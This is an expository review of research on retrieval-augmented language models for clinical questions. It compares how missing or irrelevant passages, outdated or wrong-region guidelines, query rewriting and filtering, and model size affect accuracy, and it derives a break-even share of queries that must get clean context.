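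Missing evidence can lower accuracy far more than added noise. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on radiology questions was 94.1% when the prompt included evidence that clinicians had written to support the correct answer. Adding one distracting sentence to that prompt lowered accuracy to 92.5%, whereas ordinary retrieval reached only 76.0%.

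### Guidance for another region or from an older edition

Passages for the wrong country or from a replaced edition are a common hazard in guideline collections. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, measured their effect with BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that summarises recommendations for clinicians and has US and international editions. Gemini 3.8 Flash compared pairs of editions, found points where the clinical advice differed, and wrote patient cases whose management depended on those points. Seven of Google's Gemini models, including 3.8 Flash, then wrote management plans for the cases, and 3.8 Flash graded them. Adherence is the share of plans that received the top grade, which allows for clinically equivalent alternatives.

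On 630 cases about recently revised recommendations, seven models averaged 70.9% adherence with no guidance in the prompt. Adding the revised edition raised the average by 15.0 points. Adding the superseded edition lowered every model's score below what it achieved without guidance.

The regional test had 731 cases, each in a US and an international version. Without guidance, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. The correct edition raised adherence on the international versions by 18.9 points and cut the gap to 5.4 points. The wrong edition sharply lowered adherence on both versions. The models tended to follow whatever text they were given, which explains both the gains and the losses.

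Web search helped much less than the correct edition. It added 4.6 points on revised recommendations and 4.2 on international cases, but lowered the score on US cases by 0.4. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute this partly to results that mixed in American and older sources. They also noticed that models without guidance could use British terms, such as "999 transfer", in plans that still applied American criteria, which would make the error harder for a British reader to spot.

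Google ran the study on its own models, and Gemini models also wrote the cases and graded the plans. The grader matched physicians' ratings exactly on 89% of 200 plans from the main set of cases, but Bergamaschi and colleagues did not validate it on the regional and revised cases. The size of each effect is therefore less certain than its direction, which was the same in all seven models.

### Checking each step of retrieval

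To find out which step of a retrieval system goes wrong, Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check the passages, the references and the answers separately, producing about 80,500 annotations. Half of the 200 questions were queries that patients had sent to physicians on an online consultation platform. The other half were practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which usually describe a patient in detail. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers.

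To test ordinary practice, the team used MedCPT, the most common search model in 29 published papers on medical retrieval. Its developers trained it on searches of PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles. It searched 23.9 million PubMed articles, the clinical reference StatPearls, medical textbooks, Wikipedia, and 723,000 passages from guidelines and related sources, including NICE and WHO. Those 723,000 passages were less than 3% of the collection, even if each PubMed article counts as a single passage. The team put the 16 best matches into the prompt.

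Experts compared each passage with the must-have statements for its question, which averaged nearly ten per question.

| | Patient questions | Examination questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements supported by the top 16 | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The average prompt contained about 3.5 relevant passages and 12.5 irrelevant ones. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of patient questions and 82% of examination questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker results on examination questions to the length of the questions, which include a patient's history and symptoms and so give the search many details to match besides the one that matters.

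The standard for relevance was strict, because a passage had to support a must-have statement. For the half of the questions that came from examinations, GPT-4o, not experts, picked those statements from the written explanations. Even so, there is a large contrast with the oral cancer study, where the search of a single guideline had 92% recall.

Low precision does not always harm an answer. Bergamaschi and colleagues let Gemini 3.8 Flash choose monographs (the reference's articles on single conditions) from a list of 354 titles. Precision fell from 58.3% with a limit of one monograph to 19.2% with a limit of nine, close to the level Kim and colleagues found. But adherence rose from 83.1% without any monograph to 87.0% with one, and changed little beyond three.

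The model usually had the right monograph among its choices, which probably explains the difference. With up to five choices, it found the right one for 97.3% of treatment cases, but for only 56.1% of cases that asked for a diagnosis from symptoms alone, without naming the condition. The cases also came from the monographs, so the right document was always in the collection.

### Changes in factuality and completeness

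Nine of the 18 experts, all medical residents or clinical fellows, judged the finished answers. The table shows how each score Kim and colleagues reported changed when the model was given retrieved passages.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error | −6.0 points (from 68.0%) | −1.0 point (from 39.5%) |
| Factual statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Answers that covered every must-have statement | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
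| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

All eight changes are negative, but most are small. Each model wrote 200 answers in each condition, so one point in the first row is two answers, and GPT-4o's six-point drop is 12 answers. Factuality was also the hardest quality to judge. When two experts rated the same statements independently, their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The same expert rated all four answers to a question, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute scores.

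The two models' accuracy on the full set of examination questions, from which the team had drawn its sample of 100, supports the same conclusion. With retrieval, GPT-4o fell from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama from 49.4% to 45.8%. These results show that this kind of retrieval did not help the two models, but they are weaker evidence that it did much harm, especially to GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's score for whole answers fell much more than its score for single statements, which can happen when a few extra errors are spread across many answers.

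Some errors came from numbers in the retrieved passages. A patient asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" GPT-4o with retrieval answered that the safest dose of Advil (ibuprofen) was 400 mg, which Kim and colleagues consider an overstatement. Several of the retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard adult dose when comparing products or testing safety. They had not tested which dose was safest, so the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer.

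In another case, GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage gave 25 ng/mL as the upper limit. The normal range for prolactin, a hormone, depends on the patient and the laboratory. That limit did not fit the context of the question, so the error was closer to using a recommendation for another population.

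The search also confused names. For "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", it returned text about Poison Ivy, the DC Comics character, and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama-3.1-8B described the character and did not answer the medical question. The passages were completely off topic but not random, because they matched the name exactly.

A passage can also change how the model interprets the question. Without retrieval, both models interpreted "How long does this year's flu usually last?" as a question about one person's symptoms, but when the prompt included passages on past influenza trends, they described the length of the flu season.

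Irrelevant text affected Llama, the smaller model, more than GPT-4o. Llama's statements were factual 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Llama also relied more on references it had made up. Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

### How a known fact drops out of an answer

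Kim and colleagues tested whether retrieval adds facts while leaving the model's own knowledge untouched. They sorted the must-have statements by what happened to the supporting evidence, then compared how often answers covered each group with and without retrieval.

| Supporting evidence | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, and cited in the answer | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
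| Retrieved, but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

When the search did not find a fact, Llama was 6.5 points less likely to include it than when it had no passages at all, even though it could produce the fact from memory. The likely reason is that, with 16 passages in the prompt, the model builds its answer from them and tends to omit facts they don't contain. The answer can still look thorough because it is full of material from the passages.

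For example, a model might list all three warning signs for magnesium sulfate from memory, but only two if the search returns passages on breathing and reflexes and none on urine output. About two thirds of the must-have statements in the study had no supporting passage, so even a modest loss on those statements can outweigh the gains on the rest.

Answers also left out facts that were in the prompt. GPT-4o's coverage fell by 4.7 points for statements that a retrieved passage supported but the answer did not cite. Kim and colleagues suggest that other passages distracted the model.

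The first two rows need some caution because they depend on which passages the model cited. A model that would have included a fact anyway will often cite the passage that supports it, and a model that leaves the fact out has no reason to. Some of the gain in the first row and some of the loss in the second may come from this pattern of citation rather than from the evidence itself. The third row does not have this problem, since it depends only on the search.

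Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a case in which irrelevant passages in a single correct document crowded out a relevant one. An older hospital patient developed severe hypernatraemia (too much sodium in the blood) with neurological changes, for which the reference specifies an urgent brain MRI. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had only the section on complications, it ordered urgent brain imaging. When it had the full monograph, which deals mostly with calculating fluids, it treated the sodium problem but omitted the scan. Much of the monograph was noise for this case because it concerned other patients and other decisions.

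A narrow selection can leave out a passage the model needs. In a case of Crohn's disease with a draining fistula (an abnormal channel from the bowel to the skin), the model received only the section on investigations. It ordered every required scan and scope but left out the first-line antibiotics, which the monograph lists under treatment. When given the whole monograph, it included them. Across the 3,200 main cases, adherence was 96.2% with the single relevant section and 92.4% with the full monograph, so crowding out was the more common problem in this test.

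### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues tested one remedy for missing passages and another for irrelevant ones. Neither required retraining the search system or the model that writes the answer.

One way to find missing passages is to rewrite the query. The model first answers the question step by step from memory, and the search then uses that draft rationale instead of the original question. An examination question may describe a patient's history, symptoms and blood results without naming a disease. The draft names the likely disease and the reasons for suspecting it, in the terms that medical texts use. For a very short question, the draft adds the clinical context that a doctor would supply.

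On one examination set, 32% of the passages found with the rewritten queries were relevant, compared with 13% for the original questions, as judged by a trained filter rather than experts. However, a wrong draft directs the search to the wrong disease, and the model may then find passages that seem to confirm its mistake.

To filter out irrelevant passages, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B receives the question and one passage at a time and answers yes or no to whether the passage contains supporting evidence. It was trained on experts' judgements of 3,200 question-passage pairs. If it rejects every passage, the main model answers from memory.

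The trained filter reached an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.52 for Llama and 0.44 for GPT-4o without training. F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. The trained filter had 59% precision and 66% recall, while GPT-4o was precise but kept only 32% of the relevant passages.

At these rates, an average prompt with 3.5 relevant and 12.5 irrelevant passages would keep about 2.3 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. The filter removes most of the irrelevant passages but also about a third of the relevant ones, which may be why it worked better combined with the rewritten query.

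The team measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, with up to 500 questions from each. Every retrieval condition in this table started from the top 32 passages.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Conventional retrieval | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Filter only | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| Rewritten query only | 58.7% | 68.4% |
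| Both remedies | 60.5% | 68.6% |

Rewriting the query helped more than filtering in both models. For the 70-billion-parameter model, adding the filter to the rewritten query gained only 0.2 points. This fits the expert evaluation, where missing evidence was the larger problem.

Conventional retrieval helped the smaller Llama here on average, although it had lowered that model's accuracy on the USMLE practice questions. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 62.0% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian postgraduate entrance questions, but fell from 67.2% to 63.6% on MedQA, which draws on medical question banks. Whether retrieval helps can therefore depend on the questions, even with the same model and library.

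Changing the search model alone did not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues tried BM25 and a newer embedding model, and neither consistently beat the other search models across the five sets. The two remedies improved results with both models.

### Results for nine models

The team then tested nine models with conventional retrieval and with both remedies combined. Four of the models also answered Clinical Challenges from the JAMA Network, which are published patient cases with multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without retrieval, then the change in percentage points with conventional retrieval and with both remedies. A number followed by "B" or "b" at the end of a model's name is its parameter count in billions; OpenAI does not disclose the counts for GPT-4o or GPT-5.4.

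| Model | Examinations: no retrieval | Conventional | Both remedies | JAMA cases: no retrieval | Conventional | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5% | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 | | | |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 | | | |
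| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2% | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Conventional retrieval lowered the examination scores of six of the nine models and the JAMA scores of all four models tested on those cases. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model without retrieval, lost the most, at 2.6 points on examinations and 5.0 on JAMA cases. With both remedies, it recovered most of this loss but still scored 1.0 point lower on each test than without retrieval. These results give no reason to use retrieval with this model on these questions.

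The remedies helped Llama-3.1-8B the most, raising its scores by 6.6 points on examinations and 5.0 on JAMA cases. On a set of dermatology cases, where the model had to list possible diagnoses, its first diagnosis was correct 54.7% of the time, up 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B gained 5.3 points on the same cases and reached 64.0%.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Llama-3.1-70B's gain of 2.6 points runs from 1.0 to 4.2. If the intervals for the other models are about as wide, neither GPT-5.4's loss of 1.0 point with both remedies on examinations nor MedGemma's gain of 0.6 can be distinguished from no change. The small Llama's larger gains and GPT-5.4's larger losses with conventional retrieval are less likely to be due to chance.

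### Examination questions and guideline questions

These results come from a large mixed library. A hospital that searches only its own current guidelines would not retrieve passages about comic-book characters or most of the research articles that misled GPT-4o about ibuprofen. It could still retrieve a section for the wrong patient group or an outdated edition, and experiments by Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that models would often follow such a passage.

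The tests also favoured answering from memory. Examinations mostly cover established knowledge that appears in many textbooks, and the JAMA cases are published, so some may have been in the models' training text. A strong model has little to gain from searching for such answers, but much more when a recommendation changed after its training or a hospital's antibiotic policy exists only on the hospital's own network. Kim and colleagues did not test questions of either kind. The 15-point gain from revised editions in the BMJ study suggests that the results for GPT-5.4 would not hold for such questions.

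Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of hallucinated protocols, because a model that only picks an option cannot add a dose that the guideline does not contain. The expert evaluation examined free-text answers, but only from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024. For the seven other models, including GPT-5.4, these comparisons measure only how often they chose the right answer, so they don't show whether retrieval made the models invent more or fewer recommendations.

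## Weaker models: when the gain outweighs the loss

Of the nine models Kim and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest from memory and gained the most once they improved the search. Vollmer and colleagues also found larger accuracy gains in weaker models. But in other experiments, small models answered worse with retrieved passages than without them. Both outcomes are possible because a model's weakness has two opposing effects.

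A weaker model can answer fewer questions on its own, so retrieved passages can help it more often. Ren argues that the small model in the Zanzibar midwifery assistant depends on retrieval for specific clinical details because it cannot recall them. But a weaker model may also use passages badly, by missing the relevant sentence, copying a figure from the wrong passage, or drifting from the question when the prompt is long.

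Small models are not always weak. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B answered more examination questions correctly without retrieval than the older Llama-3.1-70B.

### Answers gained and answers lost

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured the two effects separately on general-knowledge questions. For each model, Pandey sorted the questions into known ones, which the model answered correctly without passages, and unknown ones. Retrieval can only add correct answers among the unknown questions and only remove them among the known ones, so:

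net change = share unknown × gain on unknown − share known × loss on known

Pandey gave the models passages from an ordinary embedding search and, in a separate condition, a passage containing the text of the correct answer. The table covers three sizes of Qwen2.5. The net changes for the second condition come from applying the formula to Pandey's figures.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
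|---|---|---|---|
| Known without retrieval | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary search: unknown questions gained | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary search: known questions lost | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary search: net change in points | −1.6 | −1.9 | −2.9 |
| Answer in passage: unknown questions gained | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Answer in passage: known questions lost | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
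| Answer in passage: net change in points | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

The models knew few answers, so they had a lot to gain, but they lost about half of the answers they did know. With ordinary search, the losses were larger than the gains. That search was very poor, with the answer appearing in its top five passages for only 16.3% of questions. When the passage contained the answer, the gains slightly exceeded the losses for all three models.

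Pandey concludes that small models cannot use what they retrieve, but the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the questions had a passage containing the words of the answer. Many of those matches are probably accidental. A passage can contain the word "Denmark" without saying that Jutland is there, and it is reasonable for a model not to answer from such a passage. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be accidental, and found similar results after dropping the worst-matching 15% of passages. That check is not enough if most of the matches are accidental.

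The scoring was also strict. An answer had to match the reference almost word for word, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. If the scoring had accepted such answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain would have been about 21% instead of 14.6%.

Changing the instructions did not help much. In a pilot with 200 questions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% without passages, 12.0% when Pandey told it to answer from the passages, and 12.5% when the prompt allowed it to fall back on its own knowledge.

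### Losses on medical examination questions

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) re-examined an influential 2024 result from Xiong and colleagues, who had published MedRAG, a toolkit for medical retrieval, and MIRAGE, a benchmark made up of five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. Xiong and colleagues tried 41 combinations of document collection, search method and model. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, retrieval in that study raised accuracy by 18% at best over prompts that asked the model to reason step by step from memory. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral 8×7B and Llama 2 70B, were either proprietary or much larger than those that run on a single graphics processor.

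To see whether the gains held for smaller models, Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two of 70 or 72 billion, all released in 2024. They used ten question sets, of which three were multiple-choice and seven open-ended. The models answered from memory or with five passages from one of four collections:

- 16.2 million PubMed abstracts
- 125,847 passages from 18 medical textbooks
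- 1.2 million posts from Yahoo Answers, a general question-and-answer site
- 112,165 patients' questions with doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic, an online consultation service

They searched each collection in four ways: with BM25, with the simpler keyword formula TF-IDF, with MedCPT, and with a merged ranking from BM25 and MedCPT. The table gives average accuracy on the three multiple-choice sets.

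| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval, worst to best collection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7% | 68.6% to 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 77.3% to 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 79.7% to 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6% | 84.0% to 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4% | 82.3% to 86.9% |

All three small models lost accuracy with every collection. Mistral-7B lost between 3.4 and 7.1 points, Llama-3.1-8B between 1.9 and 5.5, and Qwen2.5-7B between 1.9 and 3.6. None of the 48 combinations of small model, collection and search method matched the model's score without retrieval. The three sets contain nearly 2,900 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain losses of several points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the effect of retrieval as typically within one or two points, which understates the small models' losses.

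Retrieval made little difference on the open-ended questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored these answers mainly by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the sequence of words in an answer matches that in a reference answer. The largest average gain for any model was 1.18 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that gain came from giving the model PubMed passages for one set of questions, which biomedical experts had written from PubMed articles.

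The baselines are surprisingly high. Without retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, while Kim and colleagues measured 52.8% for the same model, also on MedMCQA. The teams drew different samples, but a gap of 28 points makes it unsafe to compare their absolute scores. Retrieval raised the model's MedMCQA score in the earlier study but lowered it by 5 to 7 points here. This would be expected if a model gains more where it starts lower, although the document collections used for retrieval also differed.

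### Relevant passages with and without unrelated documents

To find out whether poor search caused the losses, Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran a smaller test on PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe research questions drawn from PubMed abstracts. The models received passages from PubMed, and a language model judged whether the passages contained enough information to answer each question. The team kept 100 questions for which all four search methods had passed this check. The models answered them once with only these passages (clean context) and once with 20 unrelated documents mixed in (noisy context).

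| Model | No retrieval | BM25, clean | BM25, noisy | TF-IDF, clean | TF-IDF, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 58% | 30% | 53% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41% | 66% | 26% | 66% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 51% | 31% | 53% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 38% | 31% | 39% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 35% | 25% | 38% | 23% |

Clean context helped both Llama models a lot, Mistral a little and the Qwen models not at all. Size does not explain this pattern, because Llama-3.1-8B gained 17 points with BM25 while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost three.

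Every model scored lower with the unrelated documents than without retrieval. Most of these lower scores are below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, so ordinary misreading probably doesn't fully explain them. The models may have answered "maybe" too often, or failed to give one of the three permitted answers.

The length of the prompt may matter as much as its content. In a separate test, Nourbakhsh and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt instead of more passages. Llama-3.1-8B's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 82.9% with one example to 10.1% with ten, while the two large models' scores hardly changed. The best number of passages also varied among small models. Mistral-7B declined steadily beyond three passages and Llama-3.1-8B did best with five, but Qwen2.5-7B did best with 25 or more.

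### The break-even share of queries

These figures make it possible to estimate how good a search must be before retrieval pays. Let A₀ be a model's accuracy without retrieval, A_clean its accuracy with clean context and A_noisy its accuracy with noisy context. If a share q of queries gets clean context and the rest get noisy context, accuracy with retrieval is:

q × A_clean + (1 − q) × A_noisy

Retrieval pays when this is greater than A₀. Subtracting A_noisy from both sides gives:

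q × (A_clean − A_noisy) > A₀ − A_noisy

If clean context gives higher accuracy than noisy context, dividing by the difference gives the break-even condition:

q > (A₀ − A_noisy) / (A_clean − A_noisy)

For Llama-3.1-70B with BM25, the right-hand side is (0.41 − 0.26) / (0.66 − 0.26) = 0.15 / 0.40, or about 0.38. Retrieval helps this model if more than about 38% of queries get clean context. At 50%, its accuracy would be 46%, against 41% without retrieval.

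In the formula, a model's weakness can lower or raise the break-even share. A model that knows little has a low A₀, which lowers the share. A model that uses good passages badly has a low A_clean, and one that is easily misled has a low A_noisy, both of which raise it. If A_clean is no higher than A₀, retrieval cannot help, however good the search is.

The next table applies the formula to all four search methods.

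| Model | BM25 | TF-IDF | MedCPT | BM25 and MedCPT merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.63 | never | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | never | never | never | never |
| Qwen2.5-72B | never | never | never | never |

With BM25, the two Llama models need almost the same share of clean queries, 0.38 and 0.39. With the other methods, the smaller model needs a much larger share, up to 0.79, while the larger one needs between 0.32 and 0.43. Both models scored 41% from memory, so the difference comes from how well they used the passages and how easily unrelated text misled them. Mistral-7B needs a share of at least 0.63, which is its result with TF-IDF.

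These thresholds are imprecise because the test had only 100 questions. The standard error of an accuracy near 41% is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100), or about 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. The 25-point gain of Llama-3.1-70B is well outside that range, but Mistral's gains of 5 and 7 points are not. If Mistral's true accuracy with clean TF-IDF passages were 5 points lower than measured, its break-even share would rise from 0.63 to 0.86. If it were 5 points higher, the share would fall to 0.50. The "never" for the Qwen models means only that this test found no gain.

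Real searches also do not divide neatly into clean and noisy. Most systems insert between three and 16 passages in total, so adding 20 unrelated documents is a harsher test. But the noisy prompts still contained the relevant evidence, which a real search often misses. Few queries to the general library that Kim and colleagues searched can have had close to clean context. Even for the oral cancer guideline, the search's 92% recall is only an upper limit on the share of queries with clean context, because some of the five passages were probably irrelevant.

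The study is limited as evidence about guidelines because none of its four collections was a set of guidelines, and two consisted of internet posts or online consultations. The thresholds therefore come from research abstracts, which report single studies, rather than from text that tells a clinician what to do.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also name the models' weak use of evidence as the main bottleneck, but acknowledge that they did not measure it directly. They scored only final answers, and a model can answer correctly without using the passages. It can also use them well and still be marked wrong, because PubMedQA bases each "correct" answer on one article, and another relevant article may have found something else.

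### Small models with guideline text

Small models have often gained from retrieval when the collection consists of guidelines. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tested three models on 59 questions about 11 documents from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that recommends screening and other preventive care. Each model answered from memory, with the whole document in the prompt, and with the top three passages from a search.

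| Model | From memory | Whole document | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 54% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 47% | 54% |

Llama and Gemma roughly doubled their scores with retrieved passages. Qwen scored highest without them and gained only four points, or about two questions, with them. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were also tested on PubMedQA, where Llama benefited from clean context and Qwen did not. Pandey ran the answer-in-passage condition on three Qwen2.5 models and one very small model from another family. The poor use of evidence in these studies may therefore be due as much to the Qwen2.5 family as to small size.

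*RAG-X* scored accuracy leniently. It counted an answer as correct if it met any one of four criteria, including an embedding similarity of at least 0.7 to the reference answer. A sentence that recommends screening from age 50 resembles one that recommends it from age 40, so an answer with an invented age threshold could pass.

Sivakumar and colleagues looked more closely at their best system, which combined Llama-3.1-8B with an embedding search. They checked whether any retrieved passage contained the answer and had another language model rate how closely the response followed the passages:

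| | Response followed the passages | Response did not |
|---|---|---|
| A passage contained the answer | 49.2% | 8.5% |
| No passage contained the answer | 33.9% | 8.5% |

They call the 33.9% "lucky guesses", meaning correct answers that the passages do not support. But the groups are based on how closely each response was rated as following the passages, not on whether it was correct. The two groups on the left add up to 83.1%, while only 71% of all answers were correct, so some of the answers in them must be wrong. The check for whether a passage contained the answer relied on shared words and similar embeddings, so it may have missed passages that gave the answer in other terms. The 33.9% is therefore a poor estimate of lucky guesses, but it does show that a response can score high for following the passages when the search appears to have failed.

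A much larger test gave similar gains. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on PubHealthBench, a benchmark of 7,929 multiple-choice questions about British public health guidance that *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) introduced. With retrieval, ten of the 11 models beat the 92.5% that GPT-4.5 scored without it, including Gemma-3-4B (95.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (97.9%). The exception, Gemma-3-1B, scored only 66.4%, which suggests that some models are too weak to use even very good search results well. For most models, accuracy peaked with three to five retrieved passages.

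The comparison pits small models with retrieval against a different, larger model without it, so it does not show how much each small model gained from retrieval. The conditions were also close to ideal, because a language model had written each question from a single passage in the collection, and the best search put that passage in the top five for 97% of questions. That is well above the break-even share for either Llama model in the PubMedQA test.

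The small models had more difficulty when they had to write the answer. On 760 of the questions, Feldman and colleagues removed the answer options and supplied up to 15 passages. The medium-sized and large models usually gave complete answers, but even the best model kept to the guidance in only 64% of its answers. Faithfulness was defined more narrowly here than elsewhere, because the judge saw only the one passage behind the question and failed answers that added correct advice from another retrieved passage. Much of the problem was therefore extra advice rather than invention. The study does not establish how many statements were false, because the judge's ratings of factual consistency agreed with those of two human reviewers barely more often than chance.

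One way to help a weak model is to give it less to write. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (Pambudi and Menolascina, 2025) describes a system for choosing scans from the criteria of the American College of Radiology (ACR). These criteria list clinical situations, such as a young child with involuntary eye movements, and rate the possible scans for each. A search finds ten candidate situations, the model picks the one that fits the patient, and the program looks up the scans rated usually appropriate for that situation.

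F1 here measures the overlap between the recommended scans and those in the guideline. MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, rose from an F1 of 0.331 without retrieval to 0.832 with the full system, while GPT-4.1 rose from 0.486 to 0.879. The gap between them shrank from 0.155 to 0.047. The small model's score depended heavily on the search, which found the right guideline situation among its top ten results in 93.9% of cases. However, Pambudi and Menolascina had trained the search on descriptions of the same situations, and the patients were fictional, described by a language model. Because the program copies the scans from the guideline, the model cannot invent one, but it can still pick the wrong situation and recommend the wrong scan.

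### Questions that the collection does not cover

Small models did worse with retrieval than without it when the passages rarely answered the question. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) compared four open models with and without retrieval on consumer questions from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. The models did consistently better without retrieval, on automated measures and in qualitative assessments. With retrieval, they were competitive only in some areas, such as agreement with scientific consensus.

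Precision at five was 0.15, so on average fewer than one of the five retrieved passages was relevant. If the collection held only one relevant passage per question, precision at five could not exceed 0.20, and 0.15 would mean that the search found that passage for three out of four questions. Even then, the model would receive four irrelevant passages with each relevant one.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to how a doctor would use a guideline system. The researchers used the main American, European and WHO guidelines on HIV for retrieval, but did not write the 63 questions from them. Some questions asked for basic facts, and others described patients, mostly in cases adapted from the American medical licensing examination. Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B answered with and without retrieval,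 and GPT-4o scored the answers for comprehension, reasoning and recall.

Both models scored slightly lower with retrieval. They often responded that the excerpts did not contain the information, then either declined to answer or answered from memory. When asked which cells HIV mainly infects, one model described the guideline excerpts instead of answering.

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues then removed the questions for which a model's output stated that the guidelines lacked the answer. On the remaining questions, retrieval improved the smaller model's answers to patient cases, including the most complex ones, but worsened its answers to basic questions. The larger model improved only on the simpler patient cases. This fits the idea that a weaker model gains more from relevant text when it lacks the knowledge to answer on its own.

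Removing those questions also raises the share of queries with useful context, q in the break-even condition. A clinician cannot filter questions this way, because nobody knows before the search whether the guidelines cover a question. The lower scores on the full set are therefore a better guide to how such a system would perform in a clinic, unless it can recognise an uncovered question and answer it without the passages.

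## Faithfulness and usefulness in a small model: the Zanzibar midwifery assistant

When a small model answers badly with retrieved passages, a score for the final answer cannot show whether the search or the model went wrong. Ren tested the two separately and then together in MAM-AI, an offline assistant for nurses who provide midwifery care in Zanzibar's public health facilities. The search did well on its own, but the assistant covered fewer key facts with retrieval than without it. Ren also chose between two language models of the same size and picked the one that covered fewer facts, because it gave far fewer dangerous answers.

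### Testing the assistant in parts

MAM-AI searches 63,650 passages from 87 documents, which include WHO and NICE guidelines, Tanzanian and Zanzibari protocols, and midwifery textbooks. A small embedding model, EmbeddingGemma, finds three passages, and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which has about 4 billion "effective" parameters (Willison, 2026), writes the answer. Response time limits the number of passages. On the main processor of a high-end tablet, an answer took a median of about 43 seconds with three passages and exceeded Ren's one-minute limit with more than about five.

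Ren evaluated the quality of the system at three points:

- For the search alone, Ren scored the passages it returned for 3,185 queries.
- For the model alone, Ren supplied oracle context for 2,989 questions and measured how faithful the answers were.
- For the whole assistant, Ren used 312 patient cases from Kenya and about 1,200 health conversations from HealthBench, a test set for which physicians wrote the marking criteria.

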